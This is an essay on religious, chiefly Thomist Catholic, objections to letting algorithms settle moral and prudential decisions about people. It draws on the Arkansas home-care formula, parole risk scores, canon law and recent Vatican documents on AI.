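# Religious objections to delegating moral and prudential judgment to algorithms

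## The objection and the texts that state it

Religious writers on artificial intelligence often argue that some decisions about people belong to a human being who can judge the particular case and answer for the judgment, and that nobody may hand such a decision to a machine. This objection has little to do with how well the machine works. Catholic authors usually argue from conscience and from prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do in a particular situation. Protestants tend to begin with each person's accountability before God, Jewish authors with the qualifications that religious law demands of a judge, and Muslim authors with both those qualifications and the idea that human beings hold their powers on trust. They mostly have in mind decisions about punishment, medical treatment and public support.

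Arkansas pays for home aides for people whose disabilities would qualify them for a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses had discretion over how many hours of help each person got. That year, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the state replaced their discretion with an algorithm that assigned hours by sorting people into groups based on their diagnosis and their answers to set questions. Most could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, while the older programs had allowed up to 48 or 56. The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2021) follows Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and lost half her hours although her needs had not changed. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued the state, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how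 the algorithm worked mechanically."

The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts. In 2018 a county judge barred the formula until the state had adopted it with proper public notice. Neither ruling was based on whether a formula may make such a decision at all.

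The state had a serious defense, which was that the old system was ripe for favoritism and arbitrary decisions and the new one was "much more objective." IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, reports this in an article with the same title as The Verge's. Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of favoritism. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials approved the program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. When De Liban proposed going back to the nurses, one of those officials wrote that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." Forbidding a human being to judge the case is very nearly the opposite of the religious position.

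If the formula had given Dobbs exactly the hours that a careful nurse would have given her, the state's defense would look complete, but a religious critic would still think that something had gone wrong. Nobody weighed her needs, so in a sense nobody decided about her. The official who sent the letter could not have told her why, and she could not plead with anyone who had the power to change the answer. In Georgia, by contrast, officials conceded in the Georgia Department of Community Health's *Important Update About Katie Beckett Medicaid Coverage for Impacted Members* (2026) that a faulty update had ended some disabled children's health coverage, and promised to restore it retroactively. Everyone agreed that this was a mistake, and better software would have prevented it, whereas the religious objection is most distinctive when there is no such mistake.

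### Delegation and decision support

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a matter without a human judging the case. Arkansas did this in 2016, when the algorithm put Dobbs in a group and that group determined her hours, no matter who had asked her the questions.

Decision support means using a system's output as information or advice for a person who then judges the case. Arkansas also did this before 2016. By De Liban's account, its nurses assessed people with an electronic tool but could depart from it when they awarded the hours.

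A non-delegation principle is a rule that a human must make a given kind of decision. It forbids the later Arkansas arrangement and permits the earlier one. But an official who signs whatever the screen shows can turn the earlier arrangement into the later one without any change to the rules.

American welfare offices now use both. Upturn's *Calculated Need* describes Missouri's system for home care, which starts from a face-to-face assessment and turns it into a yes-or-no decision. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the computer systems that decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled, and their long history of errors. Marie Noon, an eligible Michigan woman, spent months overturning a denial. Michigan has signed contracts worth roughly $768 million since 2006 with the consulting firm that runs its system, according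 to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Much of this is ordinary rule-following software, and the objection applies to it as much as to newer systems.

States are introducing newer tools mostly as support. Axios found that states are rolling out chatbots for questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that Florida lawmakers put money in the 2027 budget for an AI check on eligibility for food aid. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI that looks for problems in food-aid cases. The motive is partly financial. Most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay a share of food-aid benefits, and the national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent. Courts have begun to require reasons. A judge held in April 2026 that Florida must tell people clearly why it is ending their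 Medicaid, Washington County News (2026) reported.

The usual tool in criminal courts is a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend, based on data about similar people. Many American judges see one when they set bail or pass sentence, but the decision legally remains theirs. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 Vatican note by two departments of the Roman Curia (the pope's administration), lists medical diagnosis among the fields where AI can add to or even supersede human abilities.

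### Five objections

The complaint about Arkansas contains at least five objections, and each has to be judged separately. Only some of them depend on the machine making mistakes.

*Capacity* is the objection that the machine lacks a faculty the decision needs. A formula can add up a woman's diagnoses, but on the Catholic view only a human being can listen to conscience and discern with prudence what is good in her situation. On one reading, the missing faculty matters because a machine without it will judge badly, so a machine that judged well would answer the objection. The Vatican's statement that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment leaves some room for that reading. A stronger version holds that an output with no conscience behind it is not a moral judgment at all, however accurate it is. Better accuracy would not answer that version, but anyone who holds it has to explain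 why Dobbs should care about the difference if she gets the same hours either way.

The objection from *accountability* is easy to see in Arkansas, where nobody could explain the cuts, so nobody could answer for them. The objection applies even when a decision is correct, because someone must answer for correct decisions as much as for wrong ones. But accountability alone does not require a human judge in every case. A legislature could keep the system running and name one official to take the blame for everything it does. Requiring a human judge each time depends on a further premise, that answering for a decision means giving reasons that were one's own.

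*Standing* is about who may decide, regardless of whether the decisions are correct. A dayan, a judge in a rabbinical court, has authority through learning, character and appointment. A program that reproduced all of a dayan's rulings would not become a dayan, just as a law student who guessed every verdict correctly would not become a judge.

Another objection is that the person under judgment has a claim to another human being's attention and, sometimes, mercy. If a patient learns from a screen that the hospital will not operate, the decision may be medically right, but the hospital has still withheld that attention. A judge shows mercy by departing from what the rule would give, so a system that applies the rule without error cannot show any. A programmer could write leniency into the system, but the system would then be applying that leniency as another rule.

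The objection from *formation* is that people who delegate judgment may lose the ability to judge. An assessor who has spent ten years typing answers into a form will be poor at setting care hours when the formula fails. This version of the objection depends on the machine sometimes failing, since otherwise losing the skill does no harm. Religious writers usually make a stronger claim, that judging well is part of living well, so people who stop doing it are worse off even if the machine never fails. Both versions assume that people who rely on such systems lose the skill, which is a factual claim that theology cannot establish.

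The objections based on accountability, standing and attention do not depend on mistakes. Those based on capacity and formation each have two versions, only one of which depends on them.

### The texts

Five documents state the position, or parts of it, with some institutional backing. The earliest is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released on April 11, 2019. Nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it (Strode, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, 2019). They affirm AI that will "inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making" (quoted in Religion News Service, *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), but they reject ceding human moral accountability to it (Christianity Today,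 *The Gospel of AI*, 2019).

On June 19, 2019, a committee of Conservative rabbis (Conservative Judaism is a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform) voted 18 to 0, with no abstentions, to approve Rabbi Daniel Nevins's legal opinion, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019). Nevins asked, among other things, whether Jews are liable for Sabbath labor that machines do on their behalf, and whether autonomous systems may make life-or-death decisions. He noted that authorities on halakha, Jewish religious law, had paid the subject almost no attention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary on his website, he concludes that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but a human being must remain responsible, above all where life is at stake.

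The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, drew up the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* and signed it on February 28, 2020, alongside Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. The *Rome Call* sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It also raises the idea of a "duty of explanation," under which people could learn the logic and purpose behind an algorithm's decisions.

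The Rome Call is weaker on delegation than its reputation suggests. The third principle of the 2020 version calls only for those who design and deploy AI to "proceed with responsibility and transparency." The wording on the Rome Call's website, under *The call*, is firmer and requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. Even so, a fully automated benefits system could satisfy all six principles if it was fair, secure, reliable and explainable and an official answered for it. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan ethicist who helped to present the Call, spoke at the time of making "good and bad evaluations computable," according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He wanted the machine to support people and never replace them, but building ethics into algorithms is in tension with the claim that moral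 judgment cannot be put into one.

The Rome Call has broad support. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), and Vatican News (2024) reported that Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, had endorsed it. Sixteen religious leaders were due to sign at Hiroshima on July 10, 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The speakers there included Shaykh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chaired the United Arab Emirates' council for fatwas. Companies are still joining, including the software firm Salesforce in October 2025, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

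Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. The document is addressed especially to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and it explicitly rejects delegating decisions about patients' treatment to AI. In a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, reads the document as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said, and regrets that it does not go into the politics of regulation.

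Pope Leo XIV then took up the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican published on May 25, 2026. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he had signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labor, from which modern Catholic social teaching developed.

None of the five texts comes from an Islamic authority. Muslim leaders have signed the Rome Call, but the Islamic case against delegation has to be pieced together from older law on judges and from the work of individual scholars.

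### How far each kind of text binds

An encyclical is a letter in which the pope teaches the whole Church. It belongs to the magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, and Catholics owe it a religious assent of mind and will, which is less than the assent they owe to defined dogma. Popes rarely use encyclicals to define anything infallibly. Within an encyclical, a statement about human dignity carries more weight than a judgment about how a current technology works, on which a pope may be poorly informed.

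A note from a Vatican department ranks below an encyclical. When the pope approves it, as Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, it shares in his ordinary teaching authority, but a later encyclical takes precedence over it. The Rome Call is not Church teaching in either sense. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who then led the Academy for Life, told an audience at the Holy See Press Office in 2020 that it was "not an official text of the Academy" and described it as a set of shared commitments. It is a public promise by its signatories, with no penalty for breaking it.

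A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of halakha. Approval by the Conservative movement's law committee makes it a legitimate position for the movement's rabbis, who each still rule for their own congregations. The committee can approve two answers to the same question. In May 2020 it passed separate responsa on triage by Nevins and Rabbi Elliot Dorff, who took different approaches but agreed on a joint statement of findings. The 18 to 0 vote on AI therefore shows that the committee's members agreed in 2019, but it does not oblige anyone to follow them. Orthodox Jews do not recognize the committee.

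Fatwas resemble responsa in form. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion on a question of sharia, Islamic religious law. In classical doctrine it is not binding, unlike the verdict of a qadi, an Islamic judge, and the person who asked may go to another scholar. But practice varies widely. Some governments give official standing to a national fatwa council, and many Shia Muslims choose one senior jurist and treat that jurist's rulings as binding.

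A denominational resolution has little formal force, at least among Baptists. It records what delegates voted for at one annual meeting, and each local church is free to ignore it. The evangelical statement of 2019 has even less formal force, because a commission issued it and individuals signed it in their own names. A Southern Baptist who disagrees with it has broken no rule of the denomination, but would still have to answer its arguments from scripture.

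## Conscience and prudence in Catholic moral theology

### Conscience as a judgment

In the article that the online library CCEL titles *Whether conscience be a power?*, Thomas Aquinas concludes that conscience is the act of applying what one knows to an individual case. Aquinas was a thirteenth-century Dominican, and his *Summa Theologiae* supplies much of the vocabulary of Catholic ethics. In his sense of the word, a person exercises conscience when she recognizes that she has done something, judges that she ought or ought not to do something, or judges that something she did was done well or badly. In everyday English, the word means an inner voice or a feeling of guilt.

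In *Veritatis splendor*, his 1993 encyclical on moral theology, John Paul II kept the account of conscience as the means by which a person applies the moral law to a concrete situation and judges what to do. He quoted *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council, which describes conscience as the place where a person is "alone with God" and finds a law that he did not make. The encyclical was partly a reply to theologians who preferred to call the acts of conscience "decisions." John Paul II insisted on "judgments" because a judgment must conform to a truth that the person did not invent.

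In its directive role, conscience concerns a person's own acts. When an official considers cutting a woman's home care, the official's conscience judges whether the official may do this to her. It does not judge the woman. Conscience alone is therefore a weak objection to delegation. An official could sincerely decide once that it is right to leave such cases to a formula, and never look at a case again. To show that the official must look at each case, a Catholic writer needs a further premise, which has to come from the account of prudence.

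Catholic theology accepts that conscience can be mistaken. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6, argues that a mistaken conscience still binds. Someone who believes a proconsul's order is the emperor's, and ignores it, has willed to defy the emperor. But a mistaken conscience excuses only when the mistake did not come from negligence. On Aquinas's account, a man who sleeps with a woman he honestly believes is his wife has an excuse, but a man who thinks adultery is his duty does not, because he ought to have known God's law. A parole officer who relies on a false risk score is mistaken about a circumstance, which can excuse the officer, but not if opening the file would have revealed the error.

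Comparing error rates therefore weakens the Catholic position less than one might expect. John Paul II holds that a conscience in blameless error keeps its dignity, but that the evil it leads to remains an evil, so a prisoner who stays locked up through an honest mistake gains nothing from the officer's good conscience. He adds that a good act "which is not recognized as such" does nothing for the moral growth of the person who performs it. That would apply to an official who forwards a correct answer without seeing why it is correct. But this loss is the official's, and it gives Tammy Dobbs, whose care hours the Arkansas formula cut, no grounds for complaint on her own behalf.

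### Prudence and its three acts

In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, published on the Catholic website New Advent, Aquinas calls prudence "right reason applied to action," a phrase he took from Aristotle. Prudence has three acts. A person takes counsel by finding out what she could do and what bears on the choice, judges what she has found, and then commands, which means applying that judgment to action. For Aquinas, people command themselves as well as others. A nurse who concludes that a patient needs more hours of care, and then authorizes them, has commanded in this sense.

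Command is the chief act of prudence, because the purpose of prudence is action. Aquinas supports this by comparing prudence with craft. A carpenter who spoils a joint on purpose is a better carpenter than one who spoils it by accident, since his judgment of the work was sound. But someone who sees what to do and deliberately does the opposite is less prudent than someone who does wrong by mistake.

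Prudence deals with singulars, Aquinas's word for particular things and situations, so a prudent person has to know both the general principle and the particular case. A task with a fixed method belongs to what he calls art and requires little prudence. Calculating a pension from years of service is art in this sense. Medicine and navigation are also arts, but their means are uncertain enough that doctors and sailors still need to deliberate.

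One difficulty for prudence is that particular cases are endless, so no mind can know them all. Aquinas replies that experience reduces them to a finite number that usually occur, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. A statistician could use nearly the same argument to defend a risk score.

Nobody can gather all the experience prudence requires alone, so prudence includes docility, a readiness to learn from others. In the article CCEL titles *Whether docility should be accounted a part of prudence?*, Aquinas recommends learning from old people in particular. He quotes Aristotle's advice to heed even their undemonstrated opinions, because experience has given them insight into principles. On this view, a good counselor need not be able to explain his advice. Opacity alone would therefore not rule out a system as a source of advice, though it may have other faults.

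### When the rule fits badly

Aquinas assigns separate virtues to counsel and judgment because people can be good at one of the three acts and bad at the others. In New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*, he observes that many people take good counsel but lack the sense to judge well. He divides good judgment into *synesis*, for cases where the common rules apply, and *gnome*, for cases where those rules don't apply and higher principles are needed. For example, the common rule is to return what someone has left in your keeping, but it would be wrong to return it to an enemy of your country.

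Epikeia, or equity, is the part of justice that acts on such judgments. Human acts vary without limit, so no legislator can write a rule that fits every case, and legislators write for what happens in most cases. In *Question 120 Epieikeia*, Aquinas gives the example of a madman who has left his sword with someone and demands it back in a rage. Whoever keeps the sword sets aside the letter of the law that deposits be returned in order to serve its purpose, without condemning the law itself.

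Epikeia lets a person depart from the letter of the law on their own judgment only when the case is obvious. In doubtful cases, Aquinas reserves the interpretation of the law to the ruler. A caseworker who merely suspects that a formula treats a client harshly should therefore refer the case to a superior. At a minimum, an automated system needs someone who can receive such cases and grant exceptions, and Dobbs could find nobody in Arkansas with the power to do so.

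Neither virtue shows that whoever spots the exception must be human. A risk score, like a statute, rests on what happens in most cases, but a good statistical model can distinguish many more kinds of case than a statute does. Aquinas treats gnome as a matter of degree. He writes that only divine providence considers everything that may happen outside the common course, and that the most discerning people can judge more of it than others. By that standard, a machine that caught more exceptions than any official would have a better claim to judge them. If the Thomist argument against delegation works, it has to rest on command.

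### The argument against delegation

Aquinas wrote nothing about machines that decide, but a Thomist can build an argument from his materials:

1. Some decisions about people have no fixed method, because the right answer depends on particulars that no rule fully anticipates.
2. Making such a decision well takes counsel, judgment and command.
3. Counsel can come from outside the person who decides.
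4. Command cannot, because to command is to direct an act by one's own reason out of a desire for the good, and a machine has no such desire.
5. An official with power over another person owes that person a prudent decision.
6. The official may therefore take a machine's output as counsel but may not let it settle the matter.

The first premise greatly limits the argument's scope. A Thomist does not object to software that calculates pensions. The dispute is over whether setting care hours or bail is more like calculating a pension or more like deciding whether to return a madman's sword.

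The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the Vatican relies on a similar idea in *Antiqua et Nova* when it reserves conscience and prudence to human beings. A defender of the Arkansas formula could answer that a human being did command, because state officials ordered that hours should follow from a person's group and the computer carried out their order. Aquinas's account of political prudence answers this objection. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes a legislative kind, which belongs to rulers, from another kind that concerns individual actions. The officials who adopted the formula used legislative prudence, well or badly, but once the formula was running, nobody used the other kind in Dobbs's case.

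Aquinas's account of prudence supports the fifth premise least. He explains what a prudent person does, but this does not establish that the people affected by a decision have a claim to prudent judgment. A Thomist would probably appeal to justice and say that officials hold power over others only on condition that they use it with reason. Without such an addition, the argument shows only that officials who delegate are not exercising prudence in those cases, and a caseworker with three hundred files might reply that she exercised little prudence before delegating.

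For Aquinas, command applies "the things counselled and judged" to action, but he does not add that the same person must have done the judging. If a machine may judge as well as counsel, an official who reads "deny" on a screen and orders the denial has commanded, so the argument from the primacy of command permits officials to approve a machine's judgments without assessing them. A Thomist can answer that ordering something one has not assessed is not an act of right reason. That seems correct, at least where the official could have assessed it, but it implies that judgment, like command, cannot be delegated, which commits the Thomist to more than the primacy of command.

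### A parole case

Suppose a parole board has a rule against releasing anyone with a violent incident in the past year. The prisoner before it is 61 and has served twenty years for armed robbery. Eight months ago he broke the wrist of a man who was strangling his cellmate. His risk score is high, mostly because he was first arrested at 15.

The board member starts with counsel. She reads the file, asks what went into the score, talks to the guard who saw the fight, and consults an older colleague. A machine can do a lot of this work, such as finding comparable releases and reporting how often men over 60 return to robbery. Aquinas approves of Aristotle's advice to be slow in taking counsel and quick in carrying it out, and software makes it easier to be thorough without being slow.

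Then she has to judge. Using synesis, she would conclude that the rule covers the case and the answer is no. Using gnome, she would ask what the rule is for. It treats violence as a sign that a prisoner is dangerous, but this incident suggests the opposite, so the people who wrote it would hardly have wanted it to keep this man in prison. If the facts are plain, she can set aside the letter of the rule. If the guard's story is shaky, the case is doubtful in Aquinas's sense, and she has to take it to whoever has authority to interpret the rule.

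She must still command what she has judged right, and she may fail to do so. She can be sure that the man should go home and still put the case off for a month, because her name will be in the newspaper if he robs someone but not if he stays in prison. Aquinas calls prudence imperfect when someone takes counsel and judges well but "fails to make an effective command."

A program with a built-in exception for defending others would have released the man that day, and it would have had no fear to overcome. The Thomist should admit that this is a real advantage for the prisoner. The Thomist's reply is that the program would have applied a general rule, set perhaps years before by someone who didn't know he existed, so nobody would have decided to release this particular man. Whether he has any reason to mind depends on the fifth premise, that he was owed a prudent decision and not just the right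 one.

### Canon law as a working rule

The Catholic Church runs its own courts, which mostly hear marriage cases. Canon 135 of the *Code of Canon Law* bars judges from delegating judicial power "except to perform acts preparatory to some decree or sentence." Someone else may take testimony and assemble the file, but the judge must give the sentence. The canonist García Martín (2014) also reads the canon as separating the sentence from the acts that prepare for it. This distinction is very close to the one between counsel and command.

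The trial rules in the Code of Canon Law require a judge to do much of the work in person. Under canon 1608, a judge must have moral certainty before giving any sentence, meaning certainty that excludes reasonable doubt but not every conceivable doubt. Judges must draw this certainty from the evidence, which they weigh by their own conscience. A judge who cannot reach it must normally dismiss the claim. Von Ustinov stresses in *Ex actis et probatis dictar sentencia* that weighing evidence freely still takes careful rational examination.

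The Code also guards against excessive trust in experts. Judges must consult experts on questions that require technical knowledge, and the experts must explain their methods and arguments. But even when all the experts agree, canon 1579 requires the judge to weigh the other circumstances of the case and to state in the decision why he accepted or rejected their conclusions. On a panel, each judge must bring written conclusions and reasons to the discussion. These rules are well suited to preventing automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without judging the case. A sentence issued by someone without the power to judge is void and cannot be made valid later.

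Risk scores would be especially hard to reconcile with canon 1586, which forbids judges to form their own presumptions unless these rest directly on "a certain and determined fact" connected with the dispute. The prisoner's arrest at 15 is such a fact, but the link between that arrest and what he will do next year comes from other people's records. However, church courts mostly establish what has already happened, such as whether a couple validly married. Neither a person nor a machine can be morally certain whether a man will commit another robbery, so a parole board that adopted canon 1608's requirement of moral certainty unchanged would have to reject every claim that depended on such a forecast.

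The canon on delegation has two weaknesses as support for the Thomist argument. First, it bars a judge from delegating a sentence even to a wiser colleague, so it rests on the judge's office rather than on any faculty that machines lack. This places it closer to the objections from standing and accountability. Second, it covers only judicial power. Under canon 137, holders of ordinary executive power can generally delegate it, for a single act or for all cases. Benefit awards are executive decisions in most countries, and parole decisions often are too. A state that copied the Code would bar judges from delegating verdicts but let officials delegate the decision on Dobbs's hours, though only to another person, since canon 131 defines delegated power as power granted to a person.

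### Confessors, superiors and approved authors

Catholics have long relied on other people's moral judgment. They take their doubts to confessors, and monks and nuns vow obedience to superiors. From the late sixteenth century many theologians also taught probabilism, which the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed in 1577. Medina argued that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" here meant supported by good arguments or good authorities, not more likely than not to be true.

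Probabilism was a response to the problem that honest people often doubt whether an act is right, yet Catholic ethics forbids them to act while in doubt. John Paul II repeats that anyone who does so "stands condemned by his own conscience." Probabilists replied that a doubtful law does not bind, so someone could be certain he was free to act if a probable, or respectable, opinion permitted it. The reputation of approved authors could make an opinion probable, and some theologians thought that one serious author was enough. A merchant could therefore follow a Jesuit's book on contracts without examining its arguments. It is not obvious why an official today should be forbidden to rely in the same way on a program with a much better record than any Jesuit author.

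Each kind of deference has to be considered separately. On advisers, Aquinas remarks in New Advent's text that people who need guidance can still recognize that they need it, and can tell good counsel from bad. A confessor's advice therefore remains counsel, however heavily the penitent relies on it.

Obedience is a harder case than advice, because a superior gives orders. In Question 17 of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas argues that conscience binds more than a superior's command. A subordinate need not judge the order itself, but he must judge his own act of carrying it out. A person who obeys still commands his own actions. Although Aquinas calls the slave his master's instrument, he says that the slave takes counsel insofar as he is a rational being.

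Probabilism mainly concerned what people were free to do themselves when a law was in doubt. It did not give judges the same freedom in other people's cases. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of lax propositions, including the claim that a judge may decide according to the less probable opinion. Thomists cannot give up docility, but many would give up probabilism altogether. Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century Dominican, writes in Chapter 51 of *Reality* that the doctrine of prudence forms a conscience more surely than "the shifting balance of conflicting probabilities."

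This reply works against an official who trusts a system blindly, but much less well against one who has checked it. A parole officer might compare a program's record with her own for several years, find correctly that it does better in every kind of case she can identify, and decide to follow it from then on. She would have told good counsel from bad, and she would be following the program's recommendations knowingly. Nothing in Aquinas's remarks on docility clearly makes her imprudent. She would no longer look at the particular prisoner, but the clearest Catholic rule against that is canon 1579, which binds only judges. The Catholic case for judging every case individually seems to rest more on the duties of a judge than on the nature of prudence.

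### Recent writing on prudence and algorithms

The moral theologian Paul Scherz focuses more on institutions than on the single official. In *Tomorrow's Troubles*, Scherz (2022) examines how predictions of risk have come to govern much of health care, finance and national security, as governments and companies try to manage risk by controlling what people do. The book's examples range from social media feeds to medical decision tools, according to Reading Religion's review, also titled *Tomorrow's Troubles*. According to another review, Law & Liberty's *Analyzing Anxiety*, anxious people contribute to this by willingly giving up much of their freedom to managers who promise security.

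Aquinas helps to explain why a theologian would appeal to prudence in objecting to the use of algorithmic predictions to end worry about a decision. He thinks prudence includes some watchful concern because it deals with matters too uncertain for that concern to disappear entirely. Prudence therefore cannot provide the relief that someone might seek from a number. Whether predictions control people or only inform them is a factual question, and the answer varies between offices.

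*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green 2025) presents the work of a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists who met at the invitation of a Vatican office for digital culture. The group defends "freedom for excellence," meaning the ability to pursue the good, as opposed to mere freedom from interference. In this sense, people can become less free even when nobody restricts them, for instance when they lose a skill by relying on an app. The group grants that translation apps help travelers and that text-to-speech software helps blind people, but it is more worried about deskilling and "algorithmic governance." Aquinas holds that people acquire prudence by exercising it over time, which explains how delegating judgment to algorithms could hinder moral formation.

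Other recent writers are more hopeful. *Truth, Prudence, and Technical Mediation*, a Thomist article that takes *Antiqua et Nova* as a starting point, argues that AI can raise human knowledge and efficiency so long as prudence governs its use. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the same note, compares AI to a high-speed train, which outruns any walker but still needs someone to decide which cities it should connect. This comparison fits prudence poorly because it places the human contribution in the choice of ends. Aquinas holds that prudence works out the means to the ends of the moral virtues and does not set those ends. Arkansas officials chose the ends their formula would serve, but it still determined Dobbs's hours without anyone considering her.

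Someone who thinks a machine could have something like prudence can find room for the idea in Aquinas. He allows that a good sailor is truly, if imperfectly, prudent, because the sailor finds fitting means to a good but limited end. He also recognizes cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to an end, whether good or evil. Software that sets care hours well seems rather like the sailor, or at least clever.

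Aquinas considered the comparable case of animals, which sometimes seem to act prudently. He answered in *Summa Th. II-II EN Qu.47 a.14* that animals have fixed ways of reaching their ends. The same argument would deny prudence to the Arkansas formula, which sorted people by set questions, but it does not rule out prudence in current AI models, which can respond to details of a case that no programmer foresaw. To deny such a model even the sailor's imperfect prudence, a Thomist has to argue from appetite that a system which wants nothing cannot aim at a patient's good, however reliably its outputs serve that good.

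## What the Vatican texts forbid, discourage and allow

*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by the Vatican departments for doctrine and culture, forbids outright some delegation of judgment to machines, warns against some, and welcomes a good deal of help from them. Leo XIV (2026) does much the same in *Magnifica Humanitas*, with different examples. Neither of these two Vatican documents on AI contains a general rule about delegating judgment, and their strongest wording covers fairly few decisions.

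| Decision or use | Position | *Antiqua et Nova* | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | A human being must decide | 100 | 198, 200 |
| Treating patients | Never delegate | 74 | |
| Rationing care mainly by cost or efficiency | Reject | 75 | |
| Selecting who is "worthy," with nobody responsible | Condemn | | 103 |
| Any decision made with AI | A human being must answer for it | 44 | 105 |
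| Judgment at work | AI should assist, not replace | 70 | |
| Judging people from data on their past behavior | Be cautious about delegating | 94 | |
| Jobs, credit, public services, reputation | Full delegation is a danger | | 102 |
| Help with diagnosis, finding people in need, organizing care | Welcome | 51, 72 | 114 |

Some important statements are claims rather than rules. In paragraph 39, the Vatican departments hold that humans, unlike machines, are truly moral agents, meaning that they act freely and accept the consequences. To derive a prohibition from this claim about what machines are, one has to add that only moral agents may make a certain kind of decision.

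Paragraph 44 comes closer to a rule, since it places ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI on human decision-makers. But a hospital could comply by naming a physician to answer for an automated ward. Paragraph 74 would still forbid the ward, because it requires a human being to make the treatment decision itself.

The line in paragraph 70 that AI should assist and not replace human judgment comes from a discussion of labor, between a warning about replacing human work and one about reducing workers to cogs, so it is less general than it sounds. It protects the person who does the judging at least as much as the person judged. A claims assessor could cite it against an employer who automated her job, but Tammy Dobbs would have to stretch it to cover her care hours in Arkansas.

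Paragraph 94 fits Dobbs's case better but is weaker. The departments write that "we should be cautious about delegating judgments" to algorithms in social and economic decisions, and an official can be cautious and still delegate. They say more firmly that algorithms must not shut out mercy, but that limits what delegated systems may do without forbidding delegation. By this standard Arkansas should have been careful, though it is much less clear that the state should have refused to delegate.

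The gap between "never" for treatment and "cautious" for benefits is hard to justify. The departments base the stricter rule on health professionals' responsibility for their patients' well-being. But officials who set hours of home care are also responsible for a sick person's well-being, and those hours could about equally plausibly be called treatment or a benefit. The officials may delegate the decision, with care, if the hours count as a benefit, but not if they count as treatment.

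### A machine's choice and a human decision

In paragraph 46, the departments borrow a distinction between choosing and deciding from a speech to the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) told its leaders that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either defined criteria or statistical inference. He said that humans choose too, but "in their hearts" they can also decide. A decision requires practical evaluation, which Francis connects with *phronesis*, the Greek term behind Aquinas's word for prudence.

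A navigation app can choose the fastest of three routes to a hospital, but a list of criteria would not settle the decision of whether to visit an estranged father who is dying there.

Pope Francis gave the example of software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help judges decide whether he may serve his sentence at home. The judge formally decides, but Francis warned that in practice the program sometimes determines the outcome. He concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person."

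The Vatican departments quoted the distinction seven months later but left this conclusion out of the paragraph. They wrote instead that people who use AI and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. Perhaps they thought the conclusion was obvious, but they wrote as if people will delegate, which Francis had said they must not do.

The reason Francis gave covers fewer cases than his rule. He feared that people would lose the ability to make decisions "about themselves and their lives" and come to depend on machines. That is a good reason not to let software choose someone's career, but a weaker reason not to let it decide about a prisoner, who depends on another's decision whether a judge or a program makes it.

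The distinction also depends on how a person reaches a judgment, which nobody can see from outside. A judge who merely follows a checklist has made a technical choice in Francis's sense, although he was capable of more. Putting a human being at the end of the process therefore does not guarantee that he will use his ability to decide.

### Answering for what one delegates

Leo XIV pays more attention to institutions than the earlier note does. In paragraph 102 he warns that decisions about employment, credit, public services and reputation risk being "fully delegated" to automated systems. In the next paragraph he condemns letting an algorithm select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment." Read strictly, this does not rule out automated selection if someone bears that responsibility.

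But he does not think a responsible user is enough. He argues in paragraph 104 that every tool embodies priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimizes. If a system treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people without appeal, using it well cannot fix that. The Arkansas formula, for example, would have produced the same hours however kind the official running it was.

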